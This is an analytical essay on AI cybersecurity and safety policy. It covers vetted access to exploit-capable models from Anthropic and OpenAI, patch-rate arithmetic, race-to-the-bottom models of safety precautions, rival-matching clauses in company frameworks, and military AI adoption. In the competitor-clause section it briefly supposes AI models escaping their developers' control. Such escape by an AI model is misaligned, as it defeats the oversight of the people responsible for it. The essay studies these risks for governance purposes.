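OpenAI made a similar arrangement a little later. In August it delayed a model called Astra, which had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days later it set up two levels of access for approved defenders in its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity work, including testing whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI said it wanted to equip trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale".

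On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, to selected Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

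OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" on its own scale, up from "High" for the previous cyber model. It responded by limiting the model to people it had approved rather than withholding it.

The two companies differ mainly in what vetted users receive. Anthropic removes filters from its general model, while OpenAI gives Red customers a model with extra training. A stolen Red account could therefore be more useful to a criminal than a way round the general model's filters. OpenAI's middle level, Blue, reduces this risk because a hospital that only needs to analyse an intrusion can use it without having an account that opens the more dangerous model.

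### A head start as a calculation

The case for vetted access is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers get an equally good tool. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. After *t* months, the share still open is

(1/2)^(*t*/3).

If a defender fixes half its remaining flaws every three months, a quarter are left after six months and about 6% after a year, so it fixes fewer flaws each month than the month before. At that rate, a defender who lost access for the 19 days between the export-control order and Fable 5's return would have missed the chance to fix about 13% of its remaining flaws.

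The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model, which may be an open-weight model they can download and run unmonitored. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best of them about three months behind the best public closed models overall. The cybersecurity estimate is more relevant, but Epoch AI published it shortly before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, so the gap may have narrowed.

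Neither estimate measures the head start exactly. Raschka compares open models with closed ones that anyone can use, and a restricted model may be further ahead. But attackers may not have to wait for an open model if they can steal an approved account or get past a public model's filters.

The calculation also assumes that defenders fix the same flaws that attackers would later find. If two models found entirely different flaws, fixing the first model's discoveries would not stop an attacker using the second. There is some evidence of overlap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before the company reported them, so someone else had evidently found at least some of them too.

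### How fast the fixes arrive

Finding flaws has been much quicker than fixing them. The May figures for open-source software in this table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from its updated version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
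| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the more than five months between the two dates. Even if all those patches had gone to the 1,499 flaws still open in May, they would have fixed only 35% of them. At that rate, fixing half would take more than eight months, not three.

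The true rate could be somewhat better. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. Anthropic also removed many duplicates from its totals in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so some flaws that looked open in May may have been counted twice. But the dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, which users may not have installed.

Companies have patched their own software faster than open-source projects have. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies could change their own code at once, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who learn of a flaw from someone else.

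This table shows how much the value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Each percentage is the share of flaws still unrepaired when the head start ends.

| Length of head start | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 79% |
| 6 months | 25% | 63% |
| 7 months | 20% | 58% |
| 12 months | 6% | 40% |

The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches when its ledger showed 202. Anthropic withholds details until the disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap, but outsiders can't confirm this. They are therefore left unsure of the fix rate, the figure they most need to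 judge the programme.

### How long to keep a model back

A longer head start for defenders isn't always better, because everyone else has to wait for the model's benefits. Suppose attackers with the new model would do $8 billion of damage if nobody had fixed the flaws it can find, and that fixing any share of those flaws prevents the same share of the damage. Suppose also that each month of restriction costs everyone outside the programme $0.5 billion in lost benefits.

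If defenders fix half the remaining flaws every three months, the sixth month of restriction prevents about $520 million of damage and the seventh about $410 million. Restriction costs $500 million a month, so the developer should end it after six months, having prevented $6 billion of damage at a cost of $3 billion.

If fixing half takes nine months, the developer should end the restriction after three, when it has prevented $1.65 billion of damage at a cost of $1.5 billion. Slower repair is a reason to stop sooner in this example, because each month of waiting prevents less damage. Prolonging the restriction would only be worthwhile if the developer could lower the cost to the people left out or speed up the repairs.

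### The maintainers outside the programme

Much commercial software depends on free components that volunteers maintain. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives large vendors a useful head start, but objects that independent maintainers receive the vulnerability reports but not the tools. According to Anthropic, several maintainers said they were severely short of time, and some asked it to slow down.

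False alarms make this worse. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Of five flaws that Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. One project is too small a sample to show much about the overall error rate, and the firms that check Anthropic's findings confirmed that 94% of those they reviewed were real. But that figure includes flaws already known and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. By November Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports without an outside check, some at maintainers' request.

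Giving every maintainer an account would help only partly. Volunteers could use Mythos to write patches, as Glasswing partners already do, but someone who understands the project still has to check each patch. The companies have therefore also offered people and money. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme, security engineers check findings and help maintainers write fixes and tests, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic supports a foundation project that helps maintainers sort through bug reports.

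In the example above, this kind of help could prevent more damage than extra time would. Suppose defenders have a six-month head start and fix half the flaws every nine months. Extending the head start by a month would prevent about $0.4 billion of further damage. Helping them fix half every six months instead would prevent about $1 billion.

### Large firms and favoured countries

Vetting takes staff time, so a developer with few places will tend to choose large organisations. Fixing a flaw in a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update, while fixing one in a clinic's own software protects only that clinic. With only 50 or 200 places, it is therefore sensible to choose partners by how many people an attack on them could affect.

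The argument applies to software makers, but many defenders have a different problem. A clinic under attack needs help reading its own logs that day, which a browser update can't provide. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, which would help organisations that can't afford the tools. The credits would do less for organisations that can't get approval or have nobody to run the tools.

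Access also depends on where people live. ComplexDiscovery names 14 countries with organisations in Glasswing's June expansion, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic counted more than 15 countries, and the company says it wants to expand much further. But even approved foreign partners can lose access. The June order applied to them because of their nationality, and US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. A foreign power company would be unwise to rely on a model that another government can cut off within hours.

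### Wide access with monitoring

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that developers should make strong hacking abilities widely available in closed models, while watching for abuse and responding quickly. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Attackers already have open-weight models, which they can retrain to remove safeguards. He thinks they are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them.

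If Saxe is right about this last point, wide access helps defenders far more than attackers, and vetting mostly excludes honest people. As evidence, he noted in July that attackers had not transformed their operations, even though AI tools for deceiving people had been available for years. The surge in AI-assisted attacks that autumn weakens his claim that no sudden change had occurred. But many of the attackers used cheap open models, which supports his claim that attackers have other models.

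The autumn attacks are also a reason to doubt that monitoring will keep attackers away from closed models. Some attackers bought illegally resold access, so they were willing to use models that a company could watch. Monitoring also works only after a suspicious request arrives, so a criminal who finds a serious flaw before the company closes the account will still know about it afterwards.

The better open models are, the less attackers gain from wide access to closed ones, but defenders gain less too, because they can also run open models. Saxe would reply that defenders have the people and computers to make better use of the same tool. That is plausible for large companies, but much less so for a volunteer who maintains a program at weekends.

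Vetting doesn't keep out every attacker. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) calls for wider access for American defenders but concedes that intruders can steal approved users' credentials and that insiders can misuse a model. His company sells AI software to the military, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the rules he proposes. Vetted access therefore needs monitoring too, but the monitoring is easier because a company watching 200 organisations can learn what each one normally does, which is much harder with hundreds of millions of users.

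### When restricted access is the best choice

Vetted access can be better than withholding a model only if the danger will grow even when the model is withheld. Suppose attackers might get a similar model from someone else in six months, and the vetted programme has a 10% chance of leaking its model straight away. Withholding the model leaves all the flaws open, so the expected damage is $8 billion multiplied by the chance that the other model appears. Under vetted access, a leak would allow the full $8 billion in damage. If there is no leak and the other model appears, the damage is $2 billion, because defenders have fixed three-quarters of the flaws. Vetted access then does less expected harm whenever the chance of another model is above about 13%. Open models are only months behind, so that condition is easy to meet.

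It is harder to beat general release. Six months of restriction prevented $6 billion of damage in the example and cost $3 billion. Any of these conditions would remove the advantage:

- Attackers could already find half of the flaws with other tools, so restriction prevents only $3 billion of damage.
- There is a 50% chance that the model leaks to attackers at the start.
- Defenders take nine months to fix half the flaws, so six months of restriction prevents slightly less than $3 billion of damage.

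Smaller problems can add up to the same result. If attackers could already find 30% of the flaws and the chance of an early leak were 30%, the expected damage prevented would be 0.7 × 0.7 × $6 billion, or $2.94 billion.

Restriction costs less if the developer also releases a filtered version to everyone, as Anthropic has done since June. If that version provides four-fifths of the benefits that outsiders would otherwise lose, six months of restriction costs $0.6 billion instead of $3 billion. Restriction is then worthwhile even if defenders are slow to fix flaws, as long as the filters stop most attackers. Combining a filtered general release with vetted access is therefore a stronger option than either full release or vetted access alone.

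The restriction also needs a date or event that ends it. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding the original from unvetted defenders prevents little further harm and leaves them to face attacks without it.

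## Competition between developers and between states

The earlier comparisons mostly treated rivals' behaviour as fixed, but rivals react to what a developer does. In the invented decision, with each life valued at $13.2 million, general release was about $0.3 billion better than vetted access. If a competitor would respond to general release by rushing out its own model with weak filters, causing an expected $0.5 billion of extra damage, vetted access would be the better choice. If the competitor would rush out its model whatever the developer did, the extra damage would be the same under both options and would not affect the choice.

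### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

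A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 start with complete safety, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both have a reason to cut precautions. A team that lowers *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so this raises the team's expected utility by about 0.01. The team already wins half the time, and the added danger in those wins lowers its expected utility by 0.005, leaving a net gain of about 0.005.

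Both teams stop cutting safety at *s* = 0.5, because the 50% chance of disaster then halves the expected value of a win. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed completely safe, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

With more teams, the equilibrium is *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster.

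| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger µ, which makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

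Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams learn when they need to take risks. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, since the second team could then overtake it only by abandoning all precautions. If the two teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

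This result is a poor argument for secrecy between companies. The safest case requires that teams don't know their own abilities either, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

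Suppose one team in the table's first race commits to complete safety and the other stays at 0.5. In the model, the cautious team then wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. This supports Karnofsky's argument that a pause by one company does little good if others continue.

But the other team also has a reason to change its choice. Once it knows that its rival will stay completely safe, it can win two times in three without cutting as many corners, so its best safety level rises to about 0.82 and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The cautious team does better than in the original race too, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25. These gains depend on the other team believing the commitment, and a company whose investors expect it to win may have trouble convincing its rival.

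The model's main simplification is that the race happens only once and the first AI determines the outcome. In practice, companies release one model after another and can often recover from coming second, so they have less to gain from any single gamble. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, which also assumes an enormous prize for being first, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Both models are most relevant to companies that believe the next step could give one of them a lasting lead.

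### When safer technology leads to more risk

Armstrong and colleagues hold the technology fixed, so the teams in their model can't discover a safer way to build it. Robert Trager and his co-authors studied what happens when teams can. Safer methods may lead developers to take more risks, just as drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Developers in a race have a further reason to speed up, because their rivals may do so first.

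In a hypothetical example, two teams can each build a cautious version of a model, with a 5% risk of disaster, or a fast one, with a 40% risk. A fast team beats a cautious one three times in four, and teams that make the same choice each win half the time. Only the winner's model is used. Each team values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.7 and a disaster at 0. Researchers then find a technique that cuts the fast version's risk to 10%. The table gives one team's expected payoff.

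| Own version | Rival's version | Fast version has 40% risk | Fast version has 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Fast | Cautious | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Cautious | Fast | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Before the discovery, each team does better with the cautious version whatever its rival chooses. Afterwards each does better with the fast one, so both switch and the risk of disaster doubles from 5% to 10%. The discovery would have made everyone safer if it had cut the fast version's risk below 5%, or if both teams had already been using the fast version.

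*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this effect in a longer race between two states. Each state's knowledge grows over time. In every period, it can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states and is always worse than losing the race.

The two models give different results for close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader is most reckless when a rival is right behind it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind but still able to win may gamble if enmity is high, and the danger then falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the concern about laggards. Human players in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling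 behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. However, a simplified game is only weak evidence about how governments behave.

Risk compensation isn't a good reason to give up on safety research. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model by Trager and others, explains that competition may cancel some or all of the benefit of a safety discovery. It adds that the discovery would increase total risk only under restrictive assumptions, a result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Safety research helps most when companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, since they then have little room to take on more risk. If they are holding back because of the danger, a small safety improvement may need to come with a rule that stops them from using it to go faster.

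### Following a rival down

Some companies state in their safety frameworks how they may respond if a rival is less careful. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models. These were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Several of the companies have since revised their frameworks.

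OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's clause, in the policy it has since replaced, also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. The company would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta instead used a stricter definition of danger, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model.

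The argument for these clauses is that they add little risk. As in the earlier filter example, strict safeguards prevent much less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. They also cost money and take time, so a careful company could lose customers to a careless one without making anyone much safer.

Williams and colleagues reply that a company can seldom know the added risk is small. It has trouble measuring the abilities of its own models, let alone a rival's, and rivals may keep some of their safeguards secret. Competitive pressure also gives the company a motive to overrate a rival's model and underrate the rival's safeguards.

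Even if the company gets those facts right, attackers may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to use, or may combine two models with different strengths. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because more people will get bad medical advice if two popular chatbots give it instead of one. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. The clauses are therefore easiest to defend for a specific kind of misuse, when attackers demonstrably already use the rival's model for it.

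A separate problem is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and several companies then make ten releases in total. Each release adds one percentage point, which each company considers acceptable. After the tenth release the chance is 12%, and nobody has judged the ten-point increase as a whole. If the companies had agreed to add at most five points to the original 2%, the sixth release would have broken the limit.

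This is the risk creep described earlier, and competition can speed it up because each company can use another's decision to justify its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would help if every company made it, because none could then undercut another. But a single company that didn't make the promise would still pull the others down to just above its own level of protection.

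The race model suggests a better argument for matching rivals. If each of two teams could instantly match the other's precautions, neither could get ahead by cutting them, and both would choose complete safety. But a company usually discovers a rival's weaker safeguards only after the rival has released its model and gained the advantage. A matching clause that takes effect this late does little to deter the rival, and it weakens the commitment that would have given the rival a reason to be more careful.

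"Our rival would have caused the harm anyway" is also a weak defence morally, and sometimes legally. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable.

### National security as a reason to accept risk

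States make a similar argument about each other. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

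The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, is more balanced. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", but also requires that the systems they adopt be reliable, robust and controllable, and that agencies test them. However, it gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, so agencies could adopt models before those methods existed.

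Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes policy more cautious. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) compares it with the Biden-era policy it replaced and describes a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with the administration's own earlier approach and sees the administration becoming more careful. Both can be right because they compare the memorandum with different policies.

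The best argument for speed is that waiting leaves people exposed to attack. Government defenders have to go through procurement and authorisation before they can use a new model, and Ondrejka points out that attackers face no such rules. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which one team went further. It called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk of all and concluded that adopting an imperfect strategy now is better than waiting for a perfect one.

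Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this reasoning is self-defeating. If an army skips the tests that would reveal weaknesses in its systems, an adversary can exploit those weaknesses, and the systems can make deadly errors even without an attack. They point out that American engineers developed formal limits on nuclear risk even during the Cold War arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should add no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life.

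The disagreement depends on how many flaws testing finds. In an invented example, an army has a new tool that would prevent $100 million of damage a month, and testing it would take six months. Without testing, there is a 5% chance that the tool contains a flaw that would let an enemy do $20 billion of damage. If testing finds four out of five such flaws, it prevents an expected $800 million of damage, which is more than the $600 million that the delay would allow, so the army should test first. If testing finds only half of them, it prevents an expected $500 million, so the army should adopt the tool immediately.

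The Department's claim can therefore be true of one system and false of another, which makes it a poor general rule. Speed is easier to justify for a tool that helps analysts read intrusion logs than for a system that recommends targets, because people can check the log tool's output and switch it off. Ondrejka, who favours fast adoption, notes that cyber failures are "loud", while military planning systems fail quietly and their faults may appear only in the crisis they were meant to handle. He wants the government to build the AI test range, which the memorandum promises if Congress funds it. If the armed forces use the same model throughout, one undiscovered flaw could also affect every unit at once.

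Khlaaf and West are less convincing where they treat AI's military usefulness as largely unproven. Models have improved greatly since they wrote in 2025, especially at finding software flaws. But a more capable system isn't necessarily more reliable, and an army that depends on it more heavily has more to lose when it fails.

The example also leaves out China's response. If China answers faster American adoption by cutting its own tests, both countries may end up with more dangerous systems and no lasting lead, like the two teams in the first race. Less enmity or an agreement on testing would help, but in October the US president rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

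### Who decides, and who bears the harm

| Decision | Who decides | Who can be harmed without a say |
|---|---|---|
| How many precautions to take before a release | The developer, within the law | The public, including people in other countries |
| Whether to lower safeguards after a rival's release | The company that wants to lower them | Its users and the victims of attacks |
| How fast the armed forces adopt AI | The president, the Secretary of War and agency heads | Soldiers, civilians near the fighting and people in neutral countries |

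Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both. The competitor clauses are a clear example, because the company that would save money by lowering its safeguards also judges whether the extra risk is acceptable. OpenAI promised to announce such a decision, which would let outsiders criticise it but not stop it.

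The US government overruled a developer when it imposed export controls on Fable 5, but it has mostly left such decisions to the companies. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

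In military uses, authority has moved from companies to the government. The January strategy requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, and under the June memorandum no company may be able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A good argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and that a supplier able to switch off a military system would be a security risk. But the approval requirement could delay safety fixes, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may need permission to correct it.

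The government's own checks also involve a conflict of interest. The same senior official sets up the Barrier Removal Board and receives the monthly reports on how quickly projects are deploying AI. The June memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI lawful, which gives them some reason to resist pressure for speed, but it doesn't give soldiers or civilians a way to challenge a decision beforehand.

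Congress could give the public more of a say by writing minimum testing requirements into law, since the board can waive only requirements that are not statutory. Legislators could set the acceptable level of risk in advance and leave engineers to show that a system meets it, without having to approve each model. This would still leave out people in other countries, who can't vote for Congress but could be harmed by an American system's mistakes or by a rival's decision to hurry in response.
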